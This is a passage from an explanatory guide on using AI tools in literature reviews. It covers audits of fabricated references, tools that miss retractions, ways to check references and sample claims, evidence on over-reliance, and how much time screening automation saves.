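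This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries by hand and estimated the system's precision at 91%, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The team did not measure recall, so we don't know how many fabricated references the system missed.

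Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers, Topaz told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026). He attributed the 57% difference to reviews' longer reference lists and to authors often using AI to go through a large literature. The longer lists could explain much of the difference, because the rate is per paper. If reviews contain 57% more references, each reference in a review is no more likely to be fabricated than one in any other paper.

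### Why the two counts differ so much

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | The rise in unmatched references above the earlier rate | Individual references that no database contained |
| Collections | arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central | The open-access part of PubMed Central |
| Period of the main figure | 2025, partly projected | January 2023 to February 2026 |
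| References without a PubMed identifier | Included | Excluded |
| Result | 146,932 | 4,046 |

The wider choice of collections explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 non-existent references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in over three years. The rates also differ. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At their average of about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of the references checked, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

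The PubMed identifier is probably the main reason. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could detect it only if a person or software had attached another article's number to it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* suggested that publishers and the archive add most of these numbers automatically. If so, many non-existent references never receive one and are among the 23% of references that the audit left out. The same commenter described a materials science article, in a journal that PubMed does not index, with at least nine suspicious references, some attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

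A third estimate also suggests a larger problem than the *Lancet* count does. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025, split equally between five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to cite a source that does not exist. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, and the other 13 remained unclear.

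If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. That is about 1.6%, compared with 0.2% in the *Lancet* audit for the same year. The true share in the sample may be higher, because a few hundred other publications also looked risky and nobody checked them by hand. But the sample covers five large publishers, which may not represent all publications.

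Journals seldom remove non-existent references from the papers they accept. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which reflects better on journals. Both figures can be right, because the 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish, not papers that journals rejected.

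### Whether newer tools still invent references

Most of the references in these audits come from models that are now old. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Queen and Zou (2026) repeated that test on newer models in *The shelf life of LLM findings* and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rarely fabricated a citation, although some other models still did.

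*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) is much less encouraging. It tested models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Queen and Zou, since a model writing a short review can choose papers it remembers well.

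Searching before writing greatly reduces invented references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature, while DeepSeek had invented 13 of its 39. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic documents. Stricter demands for citations went with more invalid references, and looser prompts went with more unsupported claims. Asking for a source for every sentence may therefore produce sources that don't exist.

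### Who receives the credit

Non-existent references also show which researchers models favour. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the author names in arXiv references to real researchers. The names in non-existent references were 22% less likely to belong to anyone with a publication record. The names that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field. The non-existent works also listed fewer authors, as did the papers that models cited in *Citing Less Critically*.

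The matching may exaggerate this preference somewhat, because if a model makes up a plausible name for a topic, that name is more likely to match a prolific researcher's than that of someone who has written two papers.

For a literature review, the real references in the same papers matter more than the invented ones, because they stay in the list after an editor deletes the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues compared these real references with those in other papers from the same month and subfield, with reference lists of the same length. The real references also leaned towards productive and highly cited authors. This fits the audits in which models named famous papers from memory, and it is some of the first evidence that the preference appears in papers people have submitted or published.

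Zhao and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. Authors who cite non-existent works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, they had 62% fewer earlier publications than researchers who wrote comparable papers. Newcomers may cite the best-known people in a field whether or not they use AI, and the comparison of real references did not match papers by author experience. A stronger test would compare the same authors' reference lists before and after they began to use AI.

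### Real references that do not support the claim

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit was "simplistic". He objected that it gave every reference the same weight, although some references support a paper's conclusion and others only give background. He also thinks non-existent references are only the "tip of the iceberg", and that real references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the more important problem.

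The first objection is especially relevant to reviews. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini distinguish citations that function as data from those that do not. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study may leave the result intact, because the data are measurements. In a systematic review, the cited studies are the data, so if two of the 12 trials in a review do not exist, part of the evidence for its conclusion is invented.

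Measurements of AI reports support the second objection. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search. At those rates, a report with 60 citations would contain between four and 13 that fail to support their claim. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central, there would be about one non-existent reference in every six lists of 60.

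That comparison is rough, since the first figure describes raw AI output and the second describes papers that people had revised and submitted. The benchmark also tested products from 2025, and current ones may do better. Still, Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the high-risk claims they sampled were unsupported, which suggests the same conclusion.

Support can also disappear when a tool revises a report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) tested deep research agents on improving their own drafts. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations per report. When Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research reflected on its draft and rewrote it, 68% of the new reports had no citations. In some tests, citations disappeared even when the request concerned only the format.

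Hosseini also said that researchers are far from being able to detect ill-fitting references. This now seems too pessimistic, because specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became much more accurate when an agent showed them its evidence. But checking whether a source supports a claim takes far more work than checking whether it exists. Software can look up a title in a second, whereas someone has to read the passage and understand the claim to see that a result from mice has been presented as one about patients. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) point out that in medicine such citations can distort estimates of risk and the recommendations based on them.

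### Retracted studies

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, for example because of serious error or fraud. The paper usually stays online with a notice. An AI tool that stored the text before the retraction may keep summarising it without mentioning that it was retracted.

MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test by librarians at a New York cancer centre. They searched three tools for a study of tamoxifen and breast cancer that its journal had retracted on May 12, 2025. PubMed and the publisher's website both showed a prominent warning.

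- SciSpace returned the paper with no warning and offered what appeared to be the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chat function whether the journal had retracted the paper, it answered that the paper did not discuss this.
- Consensus gave no warning either, but its link led to the publisher's page, where a user would see the notice.
- Elicit's summary did not mention the retraction, though its plain-text view contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout and its PDF carried a watermark.

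A test of one paper can't show how often each tool fails, and all three products may have changed since. But it does show how a user who reads only the summaries can miss a retraction. None of the summaries mentioned it, although two of the tools gave access to a copy marked as retracted.

Human reviewers also miss retractions. In a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Reynolds and colleagues warned of "AI-poisoned literature". *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* (2025), a note by one of the comment's co-authors, adds that reviewers already cite retracted papers unknowingly in systematic reviews. Most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after their authors are notified. The group proposes databases of evidence that would automatically remove a compromised study and recalculate the results. A conventional review cannot do this, so a study retracted a month after the review is published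 remains in its average.

### Deliberately false studies

The larger concern in the *Nature* comment is that language models make it easy to produce convincing manuscripts with invented data. Such a study is harder to catch than a non-existent reference because its DOI works, its details match, no journal has retracted it, and its text supports the claim. An AI tool that ranks papers by how well they fit a question may even rank it above genuine studies, because the forger can write an abstract that answers the question directly.

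The co-author's note mentions a system called the AI Scientist, which in March 2025 ran its own experiments and wrote a paper that passed human peer review for a conference workshop. That paper reported real experiments, but reviewers who accept a machine-written paper on its merits might also accept one with invented results.

Naddaf and Quill document how false information about a real study can pass from a chatbot into a journal. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who detects fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published it, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had helped to identify references and that the team had verified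 them all, but that the corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

A false study would have been harder to correct, because Cabanac could recognise his own work but nobody is as likely to recognise an invented trial. A reviewer can check whether the trial is in a public registry, whether its data are available, and whether any independent group has found the same thing. The reviewer can also rework the conclusion without the study. If nine trials find no effect and one unknown trial finds a large one, the review should not depend on that one. Several non-existent references in a paper's own list are another warning sign, though many people who write such papers have probably done real work and used a chatbot carelessly.

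### Checking a reference

The checks below start with the quickest, so that nobody spends an hour interpreting a paper that doesn't exist.

1. **Open the identifier.** The DOI or PubMed number should lead to the cited paper and not just to some paper. Models also invent DOIs for real works, so if the identifier fails, the reviewer searches for the title and then looks through the journal's own archive.
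2. **Compare the details.** The title, authors, year, journal and pages should all match the publisher's record. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education. One of them gave a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong and no paper began on the page given.
3. **Look for a retraction.** The publisher's page, PubMed and the Retraction Watch Database are better places to look than an AI summary. The reviewer should repeat this step shortly before submitting the review.
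4. **Find the supporting passage.** *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that models may exaggerate a conclusion or transfer it from one organism or clinical setting to another. The passage should therefore cover the same population, outcome and size of effect as the claim.
5. **Go back to the original source.** If the passage reports somebody else's result, the reviewer reads that work and normally cites it instead.

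The last step can reveal an error that the first four miss. Suppose an AI report says that a treatment halves relapses and cites a review article. The review exists, no journal has retracted it, and it makes the same claim, citing a 2014 trial. But the trial found this only in patients under 40. The claim passes the fourth step because the review had already dropped the age limit. Going back to the trial also credits the right people, which Radu and Rocher see as part of a citation's purpose.

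A Google Scholar entry does not prove that a source exists, because Google Scholar also creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, followed up one non-existent reference and found it in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. They accepted a title as valid if several papers had cited it, so their count would miss an invented reference that had spread widely.

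People who copy references from other papers, and databases that index them, seem more likely than models to spread an existing fabricated reference. The 26 models in the biomedical test rarely repeated fabrications already in circulation and usually made up new ones.

Software can help with the first three steps. Naddaf and Quill mention CheckIfExist, an open tool that looks up references in scholarly databases. A failed lookup needs a manual check, since 22 of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool flagged as most suspicious had genuine references. A successful lookup does not cover the fourth and fifth steps.

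The reviewer should check the references in the final version of the text. Topaz told 每日经济新闻 that he began his research after an AI chat tool inserted a false reference into a commentary he was using it to polish. He knew about the problem and had checked every citation, but it was the journal's editor who noticed the false one. If a tool edits the text after the check, the reviewer should compare the old and new reference lists and look at every citation that has changed or moved.

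### Checking a sample of claims

A reviewer can run the first three checks on every reference. Checking whether passages support claims takes longer, and an AI report or a long draft may contain hundreds of claims. In that case, the reviewer can check a random sample of claims and estimate an upper limit on how many are wrong.

Suppose the reviewer checks 60 claims and finds no error. If a share *p* of all claims is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − *p*)^60. For *p* = 5%, this is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. An error rate above 5% would therefore produce such a clean sample less than once in 20 times, and the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 5%. A simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

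upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of claims checked = 3/60 = 5%

| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 15% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may well be zero. But in a draft with 600 claims, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with nearly 30 errors. The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. One error in 60 raises the limit to about 8%, and the reviewer should then look for a pattern, such as several claims taken from the same misread paper.

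The calculation holds only if the claims to check are chosen at random, which the reviewer can do by numbering every claim that needs a source and using a random number generator to pick 60. The list should leave out sentences that need no citation, because they would make the error rate look lower. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which measures citation mistakes in three deep research systems, also removes such sentences before counting mistakes. Checking the first 60 claims would be a poor substitute, since introductions tend to contain well-known facts that a tool seldom gets wrong.

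The rule also holds only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If a tired reviewer catches only 80% of them, a clean sample of 60 supports a limit of about 6% (5% ÷ 0.8). The rule also counts all errors equally. An error rate of 2% may be tolerable for background statements, but not if the errors include the main result, so the reviewer should check every claim that the conclusion depends on and sample only the rest.

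### What a clean reference list leaves out

These checks apply only to papers that were cited, so they cannot detect relevant papers that were left out. In the earlier example of ten studies, all four of the agent's citations would pass every check. Only another search or a comparison with papers already known to be relevant can reveal the other six studies.

Repairing a reference can make the selection of sources worse. An author who discovers that a cited paper doesn't exist may keep the sentence and look for a real paper that says the same thing. A large literature will often contain one, even if most of the evidence is against the claim, and if an AI tool finds it, the paper is also likely to be well known. It is safer to remove the sentence along with its reference, search the literature on the question it addressed, and write a new sentence based on the results.

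## Dividing the work between researcher and tool

A reviewer who ran every check described so far would lose much of the time that an AI tool saves. In practice, people check some of the output and trust the rest. It therefore matters what they tend to leave unchecked, and how much time the tool still saves after the important checks.

### Why people stop checking

Most checks of an AI tool's output find no errors. In *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) describe someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious mole and believes its reassuring answer because its last ten answers were good. Ten good answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a tool that is wrong 10% of the time gives ten right answers in a row 35% of the time (0.9^10). If the error rate is 2%, a researcher who checks 20 claims a week finds no errors in about two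 weeks out of three, and checking starts to feel pointless.

Fluent text makes a model's errors harder to notice. In a paper by Binz and colleagues, Bender, Bergstrom and West argue that people are poor judges of a model's output because they make sense of language automatically. When a doctoral student misunderstands a paper, the supervisor can often tell because the student's paragraph about it is confused, but a model can misreport the same paper in clear prose.

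Correct references also build trust, although they show only that the cited papers exist. A clean reference list doesn't prompt readers to ask what is missing, and only someone who already knows the field is likely to notice. Time is also short. Fewer than half of the researchers in Elsevier's survey said they had enough time for research, and nobody sees when an author skips a check.

Researchers are already wary of these tools. Silverchair, a company that runs publishing platforms, interviewed researchers in one specialised discipline, and most of them raised invented citations without being asked. One called AI "a compass in the dark", useful for getting started. Aaron Tay's AI Search Evidence Wiki lists a small study in which confident answers with unclear sources led researchers to do extra checks. But if researchers distrust these tools mainly because they invent citations, a tool that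 stops doing so will seem trustworthy even if it selects papers as narrowly as before.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett gave the best-known account of this risk in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that AI appeals to scientists because it seems to make up for human limits, such as too little time and too much bias. Scientists who trust it for that reason become less likely to notice the gaps in their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions, which could each arise in a literature review:

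- **Explanatory depth.** Researchers believe they understand a subject better than they do. Someone may read a clear summary of 60 papers and be unable to explain why two of the trials disagree.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit the tool. A reviewer may similarly take the papers a tool can find for the whole literature.
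- **Objectivity.** Researchers believe the tool has no point of view, although its training data and its designers have given it one. A preference for famous papers can then pass for a neutral ranking.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026) shows how the second illusion could arise. McGuire asked AI tools to find the 102 articles covered by a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. The best tool found 42 at first, and five tools together found 57. A researcher who pooled the results of all five would probably feel thorough while still missing 45 articles. The gap matters less than it seems, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing.

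Messeri and Crockett expect the illusions to produce "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists produce more but understand less. They base their argument on earlier research in psychology and the social study of science, and did not test it on scientists using AI.

One reply is that scientists already had these illusions. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that precise mathematical models magnify the illusion by predicting well. It is also normal and accepted to rely on other people's understanding, as when a doctor follows a Cochrane review without reading the trials behind it.

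Cruz (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, accepts that some illusions are inevitable but thinks that AI adds avoidable ones. She contrasts language models with calculators, which may have weakened people's mental arithmetic without harming collective understanding, because anyone can look up the rules of arithmetic but nobody can look up why a model summarised a paper as it did. Her side of the argument seems the stronger one when no person has read the papers. Cochrane reviewers can answer questions about the trials they included, but perhaps nobody could if an AI tool had read the trials and the reviewers had read only its report.

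### Experiments on reliance and learning

Spatharioti and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public to research products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. The AI group finished faster, with fewer but more complex queries. When the tool's information was reliable, the two groups' decisions were about equally accurate. When it was wrong, the AI group relied on it too much. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of the answer that were more likely to be wrong, and participants spotted far more of the errors and made better decisions. People can therefore check an answer well if something shows them where to look, but colouring can't mark a paper that the answer leaves out.

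Cruz cites three further experiments that measured learning:

- Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, who learned about everyday topics from AI summaries or web links and then wrote advice. Those who had read AI summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, which other people were less likely to follow. The difference remained when both groups saw the same core facts.
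- Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding but justified their recommendations less well.
- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI scored about 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster.

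The sunscreen experiment also gives some evidence against the worry that AI makes people's work more alike, since the ChatGPT group's recommendations were no more uniform than the Google group's. But the students used a 2022-era model on a single question, and similar conclusions could rest on different sources.

None of these experiments studied researchers writing literature reviews. A specialist probably catches more errors than a member of the public buying a product, and has more at stake. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested PhD-level specialists. The specialists' judgements improved greatly when they saw an agent's evidence. But they had to give their own verdict first, and an author in a hurry may not form one.

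### Time saved and studies missed

*AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (Times Higher Education, December 2026) reports on a paper in which researchers at Oxford and Imperial College London found that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster but would still need human oversight. The paper appears to be *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), which tests a workflow called AgentSLR on reviews of dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Zika.

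For an average pathogen, AgentSLR screened 9,132 abstracts and 1,102 full texts, then extracted data from 395 papers. This took 20 hours, 19 times faster than the estimated 385 hours of human work. Another version of the work, *AgentSLR*, gives a 58-fold speedup by comparing a machine running day and night with people working eight hours a day. Neither figure includes the time people would need to check the results.

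The fully automated workflow kept 81% of the papers that the human reviewers had included. When people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, recall rose to 92%. That figure overstates how well the combination works, because recall was measured against the same reviewers' decisions, so their own screening could not count as missing a paper. When the model skipped the abstracts and read every full text, recall was 89%, but this took about five more hours of computing and cost $267 more for converting PDFs to text. The extra time and money seem worthwhile for anyone who can obtain the full texts, although the model also accepted more irrelevant papers.

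Extracting data was harder. Six epidemiologists reviewed a sample of the output and found that only 40% of the records describing disease-spread models were relevant. The system sometimes confused a paper's own findings with earlier ones it cited, which could lead a review to count one study twice. These results come from an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and newer models may do better.

People also make mistakes when extracting data. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), human reviewers took about a year to extract data from 536 papers and agreed with each other on 74% of items on average. So when a tool's output differs from a human record, the tool's output is sometimes correct.

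Other tests found smaller time savings with fewer losses. In *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI*, Zhan, Suvada and colleagues (2025) tested Review Copilot, a tool that took a quarter of the time people did. It kept 99.2% of the relevant papers when screening abstracts and 97.6% when screening full texts. If a review used both stages and the losses were independent, it would keep about 97%. The tool also accepted more than half of the irrelevant full texts, so people would still have many papers to remove. In *Bigger, Better Studies*, which began with 23,997 publications, screening took less than 20% of the estimated manual time, and that share counts the hours people spent writing instructions and reviewing results.

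Performance also depends on the field. Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested eight new models on screening papers about software. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.365, compared with 0.347 for seven older models. The results differed more between reviews than between models, so testing a tool on the review at hand is more useful than choosing the newest model.

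Access to papers can matter more than either. When McGuire gave the tools access through a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

### The case for high automation

*Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (2025), by Christian Cao and colleagues, makes the strongest case for automating nearly everything. In their tests, their system, otto-SR, kept 96.7% of the relevant papers, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and was about as good at rejecting irrelevant ones. It also extracted data more accurately (93.1% compared with 79.7%).

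Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work they estimate would take about 12 work-years by conventional methods. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, and the reported spread implies that about nine of the 12 reviews lost none. It also found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. If these results hold generally, a review team that refuses to use AI may leave out more evidence than one that relies on it.

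The speed has other benefits. Reviewers could update reviews as new studies appear and include studies in more languages, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. The otto-SR team updated one review in 20 minutes, according to infoDOCKET's summary of a news report.

These results call for caution for three reasons. Cao and colleagues' human pairs did unusually badly, missing 18% of the relevant studies. In a randomised trial published in 2020, Gartlehner and colleagues found that pairs screening abstracts missed only 3% and single reviewers missed 13%. Cao and colleagues' task may have been harder, or their reviewers less experienced. The Cochrane teams had also already chosen the questions and written the inclusion criteria, which takes up part of those 12 work-years. And a published review, including its list of studies, may have been in a model's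 training data.

The AgentSLR team notes that most such systems suit a single domain, and that Cao and colleagues concentrated on Cochrane-style clinical reviews. Those reviews have unusually precise criteria, and Mäntylä's results suggest that success with them may not carry over to software engineering. It seems even less likely to carry over to a narrative review in history or sociology.

Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University who has helped to develop an AI review system, offers a different defence. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), he argues that people already tolerate some error in reviews done by humans alone, so society should judge an AI-assisted review by how credible and transparent its process is. This is fair for a single review, but transparency does not stop teams that use the same tool from missing the same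 studies.

CESAR, a project by Cochrane researchers including Tahmasebi, is running a fairer comparison of AI methods with a design borrowed from drug trials. It tests several methods at once against a shared control group, and adds or drops methods as results come in. The designers hope this will address the biggest barrier found in a 2022 survey, that reviewers did not know enough about how well a given tool performed. Of the 253 people surveyed, 89% had used an automation tool, but reviewers often abandoned the tools they tried.

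### Counting the hours

To estimate how much of the time saved by a tool goes to checking its work, suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, and a person needs one minute to screen each abstract. One person needs 83 hours to screen them all, which is also the top of the range in the Vector Institute's *Leveraging Large Language Models for More Efficient Systematic Reviews in Medicine*. Two people who each screen every abstract need 167 hours between them.

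Now suppose an AI tool screens the papers first, as accurately as Review Copilot screened abstracts. It accepts 99 of the relevant papers and about 800 irrelevant ones. Two people then screen these roughly 900 papers, which takes 30 hours. Writing and testing the tool's instructions takes another 15 hours in this example.

The tool has also rejected about 4,100 abstracts, and someone should check whether any of them are relevant. Checking a sample of 300 takes only five hours, but relevant papers are so rare that finding none would prove little. Up to about 1% of the rejected abstracts, or 41 papers, could still be relevant. In that case, the tool would have found only 99 of 140 relevant papers, or 71%.

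To be confident that no more than five relevant papers are missing, the person has to check about 40% of the rejected abstracts. If six were missing, the chance that a random 40% would contain none of them is about 0.6^6, or 5%. This check takes 27 hours. The tool replaces 167 hours of screening, but set-up and checking take 72 hours, so the net saving is 95 hours, or 57%.

In a third arrangement, one person and the tool each screen everything, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. The table compares all three arrangements. Its expected losses are based on Gartlehner and colleagues' figures of 13% for one person and 3% for a pair, and on the assumption that people and the tool make unrelated mistakes.

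| | Two people | AI first, people check | One person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 0 hours | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| People screen all abstracts | 167 hours | 0 hours | 83 hours |
| People decide accepted or disputed abstracts | not counted | 30 hours | 14 hours |
| One person checks rejected abstracts | 0 hours | 27 hours | 0 hours |
| **Total** | **167 hours** | **72 hours** | **112 hours** |
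| Relevant papers lost if the AI keeps 99% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Relevant papers lost if the AI keeps 81% | 3 | 21 | 6 |

The losses for the second arrangement are counted before the check of rejected abstracts. If the tool performs as well as Review Copilot did, all three arrangements lose about the same number of papers, and the second takes by far the fewest hours. If it keeps only 81%, the figure for AgentSLR's fully automated workflow, the second arrangement loses 21 papers. The check would then find about seven of them, which would tell the reviewers that they had to screen the rest of the rejected abstracts. Skipping the check would save another 27 hours, but the reviewers would not learn that the tool had lost these papers.

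The third arrangement takes 40 hours more but depends much less on the tool. It suits a review that will guide treatment, or a subject on which nobody has tested the tool. For a small review, it may not be worth using either arrangement, because two people can screen 500 abstracts in 17 hours, and set-up alone takes 15 hours.

### What to delegate

Someone can later remove a wrongly included paper because it stays in view, but a wrongly excluded one disappears from every later step. A reviewer can therefore delegate tasks more freely when their errors will be visible, and should keep people involved in the rest.

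| Arrangement | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Delegate with spot checks | Removing duplicates, running extra searches, looking up references and retractions, finding the passage that reports a result |
| Involve a second, independent person | Excluding papers, extracting the numbers behind the main result, judging the quality of studies |
| Do before seeing the tool's answer | Setting the question and inclusion criteria, listing known papers, screening a trial batch, writing a provisional conclusion |

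McGuire's results support delegating the first pass through a set of papers. Given all 102 PDFs, three tools correctly identified all 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume substantially, so none would have been lost. They also wrongly included 40% to 79% of the articles that only mention it in passing, so a person would have had the tedious task of sorting through 52 to 84 articles to find the 18.

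The same test gives a reason for researchers to draw the conclusion themselves. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written each synthesis, judged the syntheses largely accurate but found that they offered limited insight and sometimes exaggerated how far researchers agreed. Similarly, according to Tay's wiki, checklists that combine human and AI judgements of study quality may help with simple items, but the benefit falls sharply when a judgement depends on context.

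The second person should work without seeing the tool's answer, since seeing it can lead them to repeat its mistakes. A second model is a poor substitute for this person. The models in Mäntylä's test often disagreed with the human reviewers about which papers to include but generally agreed with each other, with an average agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement comes from obviously irrelevant papers, but it still suggests that a second model will often repeat the first one's mistakes.

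A reviewer who does some of the work before seeing the tool's answer has something to compare that answer with. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' test answered first and did well, but no group saw the agent's verdict first, so the benefit of answering first is an inference.

An author writing a narrative review alone may have no one else to ask. Before opening the tool's report, though, the author can list the ten papers the review must discuss and write a paragraph on what they seem to show. If the report leaves out three of the ten, the author needs to search further before relying on it.

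## Recording, disclosing and judging an AI-assisted review

Unless the author keeps a record and publishes it, readers of an AI-assisted review won't know which papers the tool found, which it rejected and which a person checked.

### What the record should contain

A good record lets a reader follow any paper from the search to the reference list, or to the point where someone dropped it. The author has to note the tool and its version, the date, the exact prompts and queries, the index, the results, the reason for each exclusion, and who checked what. Users of a chat product often cannot see the model version or the index, in which case the author should note that.

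An author who searches with an AI tool has to save the list of papers it returned as well as the prompt. A reader can rerun a Boolean query and get roughly what the author got, but an AI tool often returns different papers when the same prompt is run again, as Kudelka found.

The record below is an illustration for an imaginary review, with an imaginary tool and made-up figures.

| Item | Entry |
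|---|---|
| Question | Do school gardens increase the vegetables that children aged 5 to 12 eat? |
| Criteria, fixed 2 March 2026 | Controlled studies that measured vegetable intake, in any language |
| AI tool | GardenSearch 3.2, used 4 March; the provider does not name the model |
| Prompt | "Find controlled studies of whether school gardens change how many vegetables children eat" |
| AI results | Two runs of 60 records, 42 in common, 78 different records; the tool's own index, size unknown |
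| Database search | Scopus, 5 March: "school garden*" AND (vegetable* OR diet*) AND child*; 310 records, 38 also found by the tool |
| Abstracts | 350 records; the tool rejected 230; A. B. read all 230 and restored 4 |
| Full texts | A. B. and C. D. each read 124 and excluded 102: no control group (48), wrong ages (31), vegetables not measured (23) |
| Known papers | The searches found 11 of 12; A. B. added the twelfth, in Portuguese, by hand |
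| Included | 23 papers: 5 from the tool only, 9 from Scopus only, 8 from both, 1 by hand |
| Final checks | C. D. opened every reference on 9 May and compared 60 random claims with their sources; one error, corrected |
| Attached files | All 350 records, with the reason for each exclusion |

A reader can use the counts of included papers to see how much the tool shaped the review. Only the tool found five of the 23 papers, and it missed ten. A reader can also estimate how many eligible papers both searches missed. The tool found 13 of the included papers and Scopus found 17, with eight in common, so Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 14 × 18 / 9 − 1 = 27 eligible papers. About four are probably still missing from the review, or more if the tool and Scopus tend to miss the same papers.

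A narrative reviewer can report much less. It would help just to state, for example, that 12 of the 40 cited papers came from an AI tool, give the tool's name and the date it was used, and attach the list the 12 were chosen from.

### RAISE and the publishers of systematic reviews

RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) is a set of recommendations for people who write or publish systematic reviews, or build tools for them. According to slides on the National Academies website, more than 30 authors from different organisations worked on it, after an online survey with 164 responses. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) applies it to authors who publish with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI or the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

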